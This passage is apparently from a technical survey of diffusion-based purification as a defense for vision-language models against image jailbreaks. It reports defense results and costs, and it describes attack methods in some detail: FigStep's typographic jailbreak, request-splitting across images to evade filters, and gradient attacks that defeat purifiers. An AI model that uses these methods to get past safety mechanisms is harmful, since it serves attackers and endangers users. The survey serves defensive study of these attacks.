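| 64/255 | 38.9 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

After purification at 0.05, the kurtosis is close to 3 in every row, though for the strongest attack it is just outside the researchers' range. At 0.15, the kurtosis for the weakest attack rises to 7.1, outside the range again, because a few pixels have changed a lot. The purified images are still about 70% as far from the clean image as the attacked ones were.

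The kinds of toxic output support the noise explanation, because purification almost removed the effect specific to the attack and left one that resembled the effect of noise. Qi and colleagues had optimized their images on insults against particular groups, and at 64/255 these images raised the share of responses that Perspective API rated as identity attacks from 2.7% to 15.9%. Purification at 0.05 lowered it to 2.9%. It also lowered profanity from 49.6% to 32.2%, which is above the clean rate of 25.1% but close to the 31.2% that random noise of 30 produced.

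But the amount of noise doesn't fully explain the success rates. After purification at a noise level of 0.05, the difference left by the 16/255 attack had a size of 7.3, and the success rate was 45.0%. Random noise twice that size gave 38.5%. Raising the noise level to 0.1 left the difference equally large but lowered the success rate to 37.6%. Part of the perturbation's pattern may have survived at 0.05, or that one purified image may have given a high rate by chance.

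Neither statistical check could detect a surviving pattern, since both ignore where in the image the differences lie. Shuffling a perturbation's pixels would leave its kurtosis unchanged but almost certainly stop the attack from working. The researchers therefore also compared embeddings from MiniGPT-4's vision encoder. The purified image's embedding was closer than the attacked image's to that of a clean image with the same amount of random noise. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that the purified image is equivalent to the noisy clean one.

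Newer models have the same weakness. Noise of 70 raised the rate of toxic output from 36.8% to 46.1% on Qwen2.5-VL, from 43.9% to 54.0% on InternVL2.5 and from 45.4% to 48.5% on Llama 3.2 Vision. Wang and colleagues suggest that noise moves images into regions that training covered poorly, where the models' safety mechanisms work less well.

In their formal argument for this, they define a loss that grows as the model's answer moves away from a harmful text. They argue that noise raises this loss and conclude that the answers become more harmful, but by their definition, a higher loss would mean less harmful answers. The case for noise as a safety problem therefore rests on the measurements.

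A purifier that leaves noise behind could make a model less safe on clean images. Testing for this requires purifying the clean image and running the same prompts again. The published comparison doesn't include this control. The closest condition it includes is the clean image with noise added and then purified.

### Training the model to tolerate noise

Wang and colleagues train the model to tolerate the noise that the purifier leaves. They call the combination of DiffPure and a noise-tolerant model DiffPure-VLM. The defender therefore needs access to the model's weights, which purification alone does not require.

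The training data, called Robust-VLGuard, contain three kinds of examples. The largest group is 4,467 ordinary tasks, such as questions about photographs and charts, which keep the model useful. Another 1,000 examples come from VLGuard, an earlier safety dataset, and pair safety-related instructions with matching images. The last 1,000 are safety examples that were originally text-only, but the researchers attached random photographs to half of them because a jailbreak image often has nothing to do with the request.

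During training they added random noise to 70% of the images, with a standard deviation between about 3 and 38 brightness levels. They adjusted only the vision encoder, plus one connecting layer in MiniGPT-4, and the training took about three hours on a single graphics processor. The reason for adding noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ comes from a standard approximation of the average training loss:

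$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\mathcal{L}(x+\eta)\right] \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\nabla_x^2 \mathcal{L}(x)\right)$$

The last term adds up how sharply the loss curves when each pixel value changes. Training on noisy images penalizes this curvature, so small random changes to an image should affect the answer less.

The researchers tested three models before and after this fine-tuning, with attacks at 32/255 and purification at 0.05. The table gives the percentage of toxic responses.

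| Model | Clean | Random noise | Attacked | Purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, original | 50.5 | 57.2 | 65.0 | 53.1 |
| InternVL2, fine-tuned | 29.9 | 34.5 | 70.6 | 33.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 57.7 | 60.1 | 66.0 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned | 43.6 | 42.3 | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4, original | 34.8 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 45.5 |
| MiniGPT-4, fine-tuned | 16.0 | 16.5 | 53.7 | 13.6 |

Fine-tuning alone did little against the attack. All three fine-tuned models still gave toxic responses to more than half the prompts, and InternVL2 did slightly worse than before. Purifying the images with DiffPure first reduced the same model's toxic response rate from 70.6% to 33.4%.

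Fine-tuning greatly lowers the rates on purified images, but most of the drop comes from ordinary safety training. On InternVL2, the purified and clean rates both fell by about 20 points. The purified rate exceeded the clean rate by 2.6 points before fine-tuning and 3.5 points after. LLaVA had almost no excess in either case. Only MiniGPT-4 clearly benefited from tolerating noise, as its excess of 10.7 points disappeared.

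A comparison with models fine-tuned on the original VLGuard data, without added noise, supports the method more strongly. After purification, those versions of InternVL2 and MiniGPT-4 had an excess of 8.0 and 3.7 points, respectively. The training examples also differed, so noise may not account for the whole gap.

A noise level of 0.05 was too low against larger perturbations. With perturbations of 64/255, the fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 produced toxic text in 30.3% of cases after purification at 0.05, and in 10.6% at 0.1. InternVL2's rate fell from 40.9% to 35.7%, still about 6 points above its rate on clean images. Wang and colleagues recommend 0.1 as a compromise between protection and time.

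After purification, some of MiniGPT-4's toxicity rates are below the 16.0% measured with the clean image. Purification may also weaken whatever in the clean image provokes toxic text, or the model may give different kinds of answers when details are missing. Testing a purified clean image would help distinguish between these explanations.

To check whether fine-tuning had made the models less useful, the researchers ran MM-Vet, a benchmark of varied questions about images in which GPT-4 grades the answers. InternVL2's score on clean images fell from 59.9 to 56.2 and LLaVA's from 33.0 to 30.3, while MiniGPT-4's barely changed. VLGuard lowered InternVL2's score more, to 42.9. The tests used clean and noisy images but not purified ones, so the scores don't measure the purifier's own effect on the answers.

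Wang and colleagues also compared DiffPure with JailGuard, a defense that masks, flips, blurs or resizes copies of the input and flags an attack if the model's answers to them are inconsistent. On the fine-tuned LLaVA, the attack success rate was 62.5% without either defense, 48.9% with JailGuard and 43.9% with DiffPure.

### What 40 prompts can show

DiffCAP, which chooses its noise level for each image, appeared to do better. Fu and colleagues applied Qi and colleagues' attack to MiniGPT-4 at 16/255 and counted how many of 40 harmful prompts produced a response that violated policy.

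| Category | Clean | Attacked | Purified with DiffCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attacks | 3 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Disinformation | 6 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Crime | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Threats to humanity | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| All | 16 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 14 of 40 |

By the raw counts, DiffCAP removed the whole effect and a little more, but 14 of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 50%. If the three counts came from independent samples, the difference between the purified and clean rates could plausibly be anywhere from 26 points in the purifier's favor to 16 points against it. Most of the attack's 20-point effect could therefore have survived undetected.

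The drop from 24 to 14 is better supported, though only narrowly by the same calculation. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt would be more precise, since all three conditions use the same prompts, but the published totals don't allow this. Apart from the large change for crime, the changes in individual categories are based on too few prompts to interpret.

Detecting a remaining excess of 10 points, such as DiffPure left at 0.05, would require far more prompts. To detect a rise from 40% to 50% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 380 independent prompts per condition. DiffCAP also used a noise level of at least 0.04 for attacks of this size, so a similar excess is quite possible. Fu and colleagues write that benchmarking against jailbreaks is outside the scope of their work.

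### Combining image and text defenses

A jailbreak can work through the image, the text or both, and an image purifier can affect only the first of these. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BlueSuffix*, combined three components:

1. DiffPure cleans the image.
2. A language model, GPT-4o or Llama 3, rewrites the user's text in more detail without changing its meaning. This tends to make a disguised harmful request easier to recognize.
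3. A small language model, GPT-2, adds a short suffix that steers the VLM toward a safe answer. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when a judge model rated the VLM's answer harmless and 0 otherwise. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original GPT-2.

They compared the full system with DiffPure alone on several kinds of jailbreak. ImgJP is another attack that optimizes an image. GCG adds optimized characters to the text, AutoDAN generates readable jailbreak prompts, and BAP combines a perturbed image with a rewritten request. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4o judged harmful.

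| Attack | LLaVA, no defense | LLaVA, DiffPure | LLaVA, BlueSuffix | MiniGPT-4, no defense | MiniGPT-4, DiffPure | MiniGPT-4, BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (image) | 57.5 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 47.5 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| ImgJP (image) | 75.0 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 66.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG (text) | 60.0 | 59.0 | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN (text) | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
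| BAP (both) | 61.0 | 32.5 | 4.7 | 62.3 | 22.8 | 9.4 |

The two text attacks serve as a control. DiffPure barely changed their success rates, so its gains in the other rows probably come from weakening the perturbation rather than from making the model more cautious in general.

The first row uses the 40 prompts from Qi and colleagues, so DiffPure's improvement on MiniGPT-4 is a drop from 19 harmful answers to 16. DiffCAP's drop was larger, from 24 to 14, but the two tests differed by five harmful answers before any purification, so comparing them can't establish which purifier works better.

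BlueSuffix reduced harmful answers by more than restoring the image could. On RedTeam-2K, a set of harmful requests that the suffix model had not seen in training, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 33.8% of the original requests with clean images. BAP raised this to 80.2%, and BlueSuffix lowered it to 7.1%, so $R$ is about 158% by the formula above. The text components must have made the model safer than it normally is.

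Zhao and colleagues also tested the defense against BAP with components removed. With only the text rewriter and suffix, BAP succeeded 15.4% of the time on LLaVA and 14.1% on MiniGPT-4. Adding DiffPure lowered these rates to 4.7% and 9.4%. The two text components together still worked better than DiffPure alone. A fixed safety instruction in the system prompt also slightly outperformed DiffPure alone, with attack success rates of 28.4% on LLaVA and 21.4% on MiniGPT-4.

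The BAP results in the table may somewhat overstate how well BlueSuffix works, because the researchers trained the suffix model on BAP prompts covering all 13 topics of the same benchmark. The low rate on RedTeam-2K, however, suggests that the protection carries over to new requests.

Purification worked especially well on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model that the attackers could target only with images computed on other models. DiffPure alone reduced BAP's success rate from about 41% to between 1% and 3%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's stronger safety mechanisms. Once the perturbation is gone, a model that normally refuses the request can refuse it again, but a model with weaker safeguards may still comply.

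### Requests written visibly in the picture

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) jailbreaks models without any perturbation. It rephrases a forbidden question as a heading, such as "Steps to" followed by the topic, and renders it as an image of plain text above an empty numbered list. It then asks the model in harmless words to fill in the list. The attack doesn't need gradients or access to the model's weights.

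Gong and colleagues tested 500 questions on ten forbidden topics, and their attack succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across six open VLMs. They explain that developers had trained the language models to refuse harmful requests in text but had not extended that training to the vectors that come from images, so the models could read harmful requests in images without triggering their safeguards.

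Purification relies on the attack being more fragile than the picture. Here the written text is itself the attack, so there is no clean original to recover. Black letters on white also differ from their background by 255 brightness levels, far more than the noise that DiffPure adds even at 0.15. A purifier that works as intended should keep large letters readable.

Gong and colleagues tried adding random noise as a defense and found it ineffective. The MM-Vet tests by Wang and colleagues help to explain this, because models given noisy images could still read most of what they could read without the noise. Random noise of about 26 brightness levels lowered InternVL2's score on questions that require only reading from 71.9 to 66.8 and LLaVA's from 23.9 to 21.9, while MiniGPT-4's rose from 13.5 to 16.9.

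JailGuard, another defense that alters the image, also worked better against perturbation attacks than against images that show a harmful request. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested it on a newer model, LLaVA-OneVision. On MM-SafetyBench, whose images show the request as typed words, a generated picture or both, JailGuard lowered the attack success rate from 36.5% to 30.2%, a relative reduction of 17%. Against eight versions of a perturbation attack, the reductions were 31% to 50%.

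The contrast was less clear on Qwen2.5-VL, where JailGuard cut the attack success rate by 43% on MM-SafetyBench and by 24% to 81% for the perturbation attacks. JailGuard detects attacks by comparing answers and doesn't purify the image, so these figures are only indirect evidence about diffusion purifiers.

A strong enough purifier could block visible requests by making them unreadable, but it would also make text that the user needs unreadable. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) reports that DiffPure almost completely stopped prompt injection, in which an image makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. DiffPure also lowered MM-Vet scores markedly, most of all on questions that require reading. In one example, it distorted a wine list so badly that the model could no longer add up the prices of two bottles. An attacker can write a harmful request in large letters, so as purification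 gets stronger, small print like this would probably become unreadable long before the request did.

Stopping requests that are visible in an image requires a defense that responds to the image's content. Gong and colleagues found that extracting the text and checking it with a filter was also ineffective, and they designed variants of FigStep to evade this defense. They also attacked GPT-4V and GPT-4o by splitting a request across several harmless-looking images. Fu, Lou and colleagues had a more promising result when they identified directions in the model's internal activations associated with harmful answers and suppressed those directions. This lowered the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench to about 9% for both models, but it requires access to the model's weights.

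## Measuring the cost in accuracy and time

To measure what ordinary users lose, a defender tests a VLM on the same unattacked images and questions with and without the purifier. The prompts and the model's settings stay the same, so any difference comes from the purifier. A defender who has also retrained the model to tolerate noise should compare the results with the original model's, because retraining can lower accuracy too.

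### Clean cost by task

Fu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 500 clean images from each of four benchmarks. They ran DiffPure at a noise level of 0.075. The results differ widely between tasks, so the table lists them separately, with CIDEr scores for captions and percentages for questions.

| Defense | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 37.1 |
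| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 74.8 | 68.8 | 34.6 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 20.9 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 75.0 | 70.3 | 28.3 |

On clean images, DiffPure lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 7.2 points on VQAv2 and 16.2 points on TextVQA. LLaVA answered far fewer TextVQA questions correctly without purification, so it lost 44% of its correct answers there, compared with 10% on VQAv2. With DiffCAP, it lost 24% on TextVQA and 6% on VQAv2. OpenFlamingo's accuracy on TextVQA also fell, from 23.8% to 13.6% with DiffPure and to 18.6% with DiffCAP.

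Small differences in these figures may be due to chance. If a purifier changes whether the answer is correct for 10% of the questions, a test with 500 questions measures the accuracy lost on clean images to within about 2.8 points either way. Measuring it to within 1 point would take about 3,800. The 2.5 points that LLaVA lost on TextVQA with JPEG-DL could therefore be due to chance, but DiffPure's 16.2-point loss could not.

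A purifier that only slightly lowers a model's scores on clean images is of little use if it doesn't protect the model from adversarial ones. CLIPure lowered none of LLaVA's four clean-image scores by more than 1.2 points, but it barely protected the model.

### Why reading suffers most

A teddy bear in a purified image can differ from the original in every pixel and still look like a teddy bear, but a letter may depend on only a few pixels. At 0.075, the noise has a standard deviation of 33 brightness levels. Over a 30-by-30-pixel patch of fur, it averages out to about 1 level, so the patch keeps its overall color. The bottom bar that distinguishes an E from an F in small print might cover only six pixels, over which the noise averages out to about 13 levels. If the print is faint, this can hide the bar, and the denoiser may then draw the wrong letter.

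Scoring is also stricter when the model has to read text in an image. A TextVQA answer usually has to contain the exact word, whereas "teddy bear" is still a correct description if the picture changes slightly. If the defender has to shrink the image to fit the diffusion model, small letters lose detail before the purifier adds any noise.

Lin and colleagues purified only part of each TextVQA image, at a noise level of 0.2, to confirm where the damage occurs. Purifying just the areas with text lowered accuracy about as much as purifying the whole image, while purifying everything else caused no measurable loss. A defender therefore can't preserve a model's ability to read text by leaving the background unpurified.

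JPEG-DL did not have this problem. With it, LLaVA lost 7% of its correct answers on TextVQA and 8% on VQAv2. Printed letters have strong edges, which produce large coefficients that mostly survive JPEG's rounding, and JPEG doesn't add new strokes.

### Why a caption score can rise

With DiffCAP, LLaVA's CIDEr score on clean COCO images rose from 115.5 to 120.4. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches those people wrote, which usually name the main objects and leave out most of the background. Purification may raise the score by removing small background details that the model would otherwise mention.

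The rise may also be chance. In a separate test on 100 images, DiffCAP lowered LLaVA's COCO score from 125.9 to 122.2, while OpenFlamingo's rose from 90.1 to 92.4. With DiffPure, LLaVA scored 106.5 on purified clean images and 108.4 on purified images that had been attacked at 2/255. An attack is unlikely to improve captions, so a difference of about two points probably means little.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether purification makes a model imagine objects, using POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects appear in a picture. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's F1 score, which penalizes both imagined and missed objects, was 0.5 to 1.3 points higher with DiffCAP across all three categories of question. Fu and colleagues suggest that purification removes misleading details, though gains this small need a repeat test.

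### How closely the purified image matches the original

Image-fidelity measures compare the purified picture with the clean original without running a VLM. The most common is PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which depends on the average squared difference between pixel values, MSE:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The result is in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares features that a neural network extracts from the two images, and a lower value means people would probably find the images more alike. The CLIP score uses CLIP to measure how similar the two images are in meaning, and a higher value means a closer match.

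Fu and colleagues applied all three measures to COCO images that they had attacked at 4/255 and then purified for LLaVA:

| Measure | DiffPure | DiffCAP |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | 25.4 | 29.8 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| CLIP score (higher is better) | 0.849 | 0.893 |

DiffCAP also did better on Flickr30k and on images attacked for OpenFlamingo. Repeating the measurements on purified clean images would show how much of the difference comes from the purifier alone.

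Good fidelity doesn't guarantee that the model can still answer a question. Suppose a purifier makes one word in a 256 by 256 image unreadable by changing every pixel in a 40 by 12 area by 100 levels, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The PSNR is still 29.5, about the same as DiffCAP's average, but a user who asked about that word would get a wrong answer.

*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) shows that purification can move an attacked image further from its original. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures attacked at 8/255, DiffPure at a noise level of 0.25 lowered PSNR from 34.2 to 24.1 and raised LPIPS from 0.155 to 0.262.

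### Images unlike the training data

DiffPure and DiffCAP usually rely on a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a defender may have to retrain it for other kinds of images.

Tests on clean images with CLIP as the classifier support this concern, at least for DiffPure. It barely changed accuracy on Caltech-101, a set of object pictures (83.3% to 83.6%), but lowered it from 87.9% to 81.0% on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions such as drawings and sculptures. DiffCAP lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on both, probably because it adds less noise, so the diffusion model has less to redraw.

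Under attack at 4/255, CLIP with DiffPure kept slightly more of its normal accuracy on black-and-white sketches (86%) than on photographs (84%). Perturbations that survived purification may account for part of the losses.

In all these tests, CLIP has to name the main object in a picture. The results don't show whether a model could still read a purified chart or find a small abnormality in a purified medical scan, so a defender who expects such images would have to test purification on them separately.

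### Where the time goes

Fu and colleagues also measured how much time and memory each defense adds when processing one image at a time. These figures exclude the time and memory that the VLM itself uses.

| Defense | Time per image | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG-DL | 0.01 s | none (runs on the CPU) |
| DiffCAP | 1.1 s | 2.5 GB |
| DiffPure | 2.3 s | 2.7 GB |

DiffCAP and DiffPure need similar amounts of memory because a diffusion purifier runs the same network at every step, so extra steps add time but little memory. For comparison, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA take up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter.

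Nearly all of a diffusion purifier's time is spent on denoising. On an older GPU, Nie and colleagues measured 5.58 seconds per ImageNet picture at a noise level of 0.05, 11.13 seconds at 0.1 and 17.14 seconds at 0.15. With a reverse step size of 0.001, these levels take 50, 100 and 150 steps, or about 0.11 seconds per step. Classifying the picture without purification took 0.06 seconds. They concluded that DiffPure was unsuitable for real-time use.

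Choosing the noise level adds little to DiffCAP's running time. Each round takes about 4 milliseconds to add noise and 6 to compute the embedding, so three rounds take about 30 milliseconds, less than 3% of the total. Calibrating the threshold takes 3.4 seconds but is done only once. DiffCAP skips about two thirds of DiffPure's diffusion steps but still takes about half as long, so some of the work probably takes the same time at any noise level.

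### What each shortcut gives up

Adding less noise is the simplest way to save time because denoising then takes fewer steps, but it also lets stronger perturbations survive.

A purifier can also take fewer, longer steps from the same noise level. Lin and colleagues reduced the number of network runs from 200 to 4 without measurably increasing the loss of accuracy on clean images. This cut the time for one purification of a web page from 45.57 to 1.05 seconds.

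Fast samplers often leave out the fresh random noise that DiffPure adds at each step. This can lower robust accuracy, and measuring only clean accuracy won't reveal the loss. In a CIFAR-10 test, leaving out the noise sharply lowered robust accuracy, while clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.8%.

One-step denoising saves the most time. Lei and colleagues' purifier, OSCP (One Step Control Purification), takes about 0.1 seconds for an ImageNet picture, compared with about 11 seconds for DiffPure in their tests. They started from Stable Diffusion, a model that works on a compressed version of the image, and trained it by consistency distillation. This method trains the network to give the same clean result from any point along a denoising path, so it can produce that result in one step. To limit the loss of detail, OSCP also gives the network a map of the edges in the suspect image.

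OSCP always takes one step, so adding more noise doesn't take longer, but it still reduces clean accuracy. Lei and colleagues tested several noise levels using a ResNet-50 classifier, 500 ImageNet images and attacks at 8/255. OSCP adds noise to the compressed image, so its noise levels aren't directly comparable with DiffPure's.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
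| 0.02 | 81.2 | 43.4 |
| 0.06 | 81.4 | 56.0 |
| 0.1 | 81.2 | 59.4 |
| 0.2 | 79.2 | 66.4 |
| 0.25 | 76.6 | 68.4 |

On the full test set of 10,000 pictures, OSCP lowered clean accuracy from 80.6% to 77.6%, while DiffPure lowered it to 75.8%. But OSCP, unlike DiffPure, needs special training on attacked examples. Its denoising step also adds no fresh randomness.

Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, describe a similar purifier that takes about 0.2 seconds per image. Like OSCP, it uses edge maps to limit the loss of detail. With the purifier, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.8%, compared with 96.4% for an undefended classifier. Neither group tested its purifier on a VLM, so the effect of these shortcuts on reading is unknown.

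### Vision encoders trained on attacks

An adversarially trained encoder adds no time or memory at inference, because it replaces the original encoder. However, the developer has to train it, and it makes the model less accurate on clean images. Fu and colleagues tested two versions each of TeCoA and FARE, one trained on perturbations of up to 2/255 and the other on perturbations of up to 4/255. The table shows how much each version lowered LLaVA's scores on clean images, with DiffCAP for comparison.

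| Defense | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 17.1 | 20.4 | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 27.2 | 28.9 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 13.1 | 15.9 | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| DiffCAP | −4.9 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

Training on larger perturbations reduced clean accuracy more on every benchmark. FARE lost less accuracy than TeCoA, probably because its vectors stay closer to the ones LLaVA's language model was trained to read. FARE learns to keep the vectors of attacked images close to those the original encoder gives for clean images, while TeCoA learns to match attacked images to their ImageNet labels.

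The milder version of FARE reduced accuracy on clean images less than DiffCAP did on both sets of questions, but it protected much less against attacks. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA answered 9.1% of TextVQA questions correctly with the milder FARE encoder and 28.9% with DiffCAP, though the attacker knew about the encoder and not about DiffCAP.

An operator can also let trusted images skip the purifier. Doing the same with a retrained encoder would require keeping the original encoder as well.

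### Serving a million images a day

For a service that receives a million images a day, JPEG-DL would need less than 3 hours of CPU time a day, at 0.01 seconds per image. DiffCAP, at 1.1 seconds, would need about 306 GPU-hours, or 13 GPUs running around the clock. DiffPure, at 2.3 seconds, would need about 639 GPU-hours, or 27 GPUs.

Those figures assume steady traffic, so a service with busy periods would need more GPUs or have longer queues. Processing several images together might reduce the GPU-hours, because the published times are for one image at a time. Raising DiffPure's noise level from 0.075 to 0.1, the level recommended for defending against jailbreaks, would increase its total to about 850 GPU-hours. A one-step purifier that takes 0.1 seconds per image would need about 28 GPU-hours, if it worked for VLMs.

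The number of correct answers lost each day depends on how many of the service's million questions require reading. This estimate assumes the same losses as on TextVQA for those questions and the same losses as on VQAv2 for the rest. If 10% of the questions required reading, the service would give about 81,000 fewer correct answers a day with DiffPure, 54,000 fewer with JPEG-DL and 47,000 fewer with DiffCAP. If half did, the losses would be about 117,000, 41,000 and 65,000, respectively. DiffCAP therefore loses less accuracy than JPEG-DL only when fewer than about 19% of the questions require reading. That threshold is uncertain because it depends on small differences in accuracy measured on tests of 500 questions.

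## Attacking a diffusion purifier to measure its robustness

High robust accuracy can mean that a purifier works, or only that the attack was weak. GDMP, the guided purifier from 2022, kept 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the attackers had computed their gradients as if the purifier were absent. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) computed the gradients through the purifier in *DiffBreak*, and accuracy fell to 19.5%.

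Researchers developed these attacks on image classifiers, whose answers are easy to score. Unless noted otherwise, the budgets below are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

### Why the gradient is hard to compute

The attacker needs the gradient of the loss $L(F(P(x)), y)$ with respect to each pixel of the image $x$, where $P$ is the purifier, $F$ the classifier and $y$ the correct label. Computing the gradient requires backpropagating through the classifier and then through every denoising step. At a noise level of 0.1, DiffPure runs its network 100 times. The network has tens of layers, so backpropagation passes through thousands of layers in total.

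Ordinary software stores the output of every layer until the gradient has passed back through it, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Kang, Song and Li (2023) found in *DiffAttack* that an earlier attack of this kind ran out of memory before 30 steps, even on tiny CIFAR-10 images. The gradient can also vanish or explode. If each of 100 steps shrank it by 10%, less than 0.003% would remain, and if each step enlarged it by 10%, it would grow almost 14,000-fold.

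Randomness also makes the attack harder. The purifier draws new noise each time it runs, so even an exact gradient is correct only for the run that produced it.

### BPDA and EOT

BPDA avoids the long path. The attacker runs the real purifier forward, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient directly to the original image:

$$\nabla_x L(F(P(x)), y) \;\approx\; \nabla_z L(F(z), y)\,\Big|_{z = P(x)}$$

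An attacker can approximate the purifier's gradient by assuming that every small pixel change passes through unaltered. This takes little memory, but it's a poor approximation for a diffusion purifier, which shrinks some changes and redirects others.

EOT deals with the randomness by averaging the gradient over $N$ runs:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(F(P(x;\xi_n)), y)$$

where $\xi_n$ stands for all the random numbers in run $n$. The random error in $g$ shrinks with the square root of $N$, so 128 runs leave about 28% of the error that 10 runs do. In tests on DiffPure, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured 69.0% accuracy when the attacker used one run per step and 56.0% with ten.

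An attacker can combine EOT with BPDA or with gradients that pass through the purifier. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compares the two kinds of gradient on CIFAR-10. Its table gives the percent accuracy under attack and includes ADP, an earlier purifier built on a score network, and DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion.

| Purifier | BPDA | Gradients through the purifier |
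|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.4 | 46.8 |
| GDMP | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| ADP | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| DISCO | 47.2 | 0.0 |

Many developers of purifiers had treated BPDA as the strongest practical attack, so their published accuracies were probably much too high.

### The adjoint method and the surrogate process

Nie and colleagues computed gradients through DiffPure with the adjoint method. This method treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation. It recovers the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction, so the attacker doesn't have to store the individual steps. In theory the gradient is exact, but in practice its accuracy depends on how precisely the software solves the equations.

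Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. If the defense takes 100 steps, the attacker might use 10, which is few enough to keep every step in memory and backpropagate through them. The attacker then tests the finished image on the real 100-step purifier. Under the same attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with surrogate gradients.

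A similar correction reversed the conclusion about SODEF, a defense that doesn't use diffusion. The classifier alone scored 53.7% under attack. With SODEF, it scored 57.8% when the attack used adjoint gradients, an apparent gain of about 4 points, but 49.3% when the attack used direct gradients, a loss of about 4 points.

Lee and Kim also found that plain PGD with EOT was stronger than AutoAttack, which left DiffPure at 63.6%. One likely reason is that attack software often stops working on an image after one misclassification, even though a random defense may classify the same image correctly on the next run. Kang and colleagues therefore keep optimizing images after they are misclassified.

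### DiffAttack and exact gradients

Kang and colleagues' attack, DiffAttack, saves memory by computing the gradient one denoising step at a time. Programmers call this checkpointing:

1. Run the purifier forward and store only the image after each step.
2. Take the stored image from just before the last step and repeat that step, this time keeping the output of every layer.
3. Pass the gradient back through this one step, then delete the layer outputs.
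4. Do the same for the step before it, and continue back to the noised image.
5. Multiply the gradient by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, the factor by which the forward process scaled the original image.

Memory use stays almost constant, however many steps there are, and the cost is one extra forward pass. In principle the gradient is exact.

DiffAttack also changes the loss so that less of it has to travel the whole path. The purifier passes each noise level twice, once while adding noise and once while removing it, which gives two images $x_t$ and $x'_t$. The attacker pushes them apart while also raising the classifier's loss $\mathcal{L}_{cls}$:

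$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{cls} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[w(t)\,d(x_t, x'_t)\big]$$

Here $d$ is a distance, and $\lambda$ and $w(t)$ weight it. Differences that appear early in the denoising are only a few steps from the input, so their gradients are less likely to vanish.

On CIFAR-10, DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's accuracy from the original 70.6% to 46.9%. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy from 40.9% to 28.1% with a ResNet-50 and from 43.2% to 32.8% with a DeiT-S. But DiffAttack's extra loss may not have been necessary, since Kassis and colleagues later lowered accuracy to 48.1% on CIFAR-10 with exact gradients and only ten attack steps.

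Attacks without gradients were far weaker. Square Attack, which had revealed CLIPure's weakness, left DiffPure at 82.8%. A successful Square Attack shows that a defense is weak, but its failure against a random purifier is little evidence that the defense is strong.

### DiffHammer and the runs that matter

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that some runs of the purifier are easier to attack than others, so averaging over all of them, as EOT does, can obscure the direction of attack that would defeat the vulnerable ones. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable runs and works within 10 to 30 steps.

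DiffHammer also counts successful attacks differently. Most earlier tests purified the finished adversarial image once and recorded the label. DiffHammer purifies the image several times during the attack and counts a success if any of the results is misclassified. By this stricter measure, it reports 22.7% accuracy for DiffPure and 27.5% for GDMP, both with ten purifications at each step.

### DiffBreak's argument that gradients steer the denoiser

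Supporters of diffusion purification have a theoretical reason to expect it to work. If the score network is accurate, the probability that an input $x$ comes out as the purified image $\hat{x}$ is

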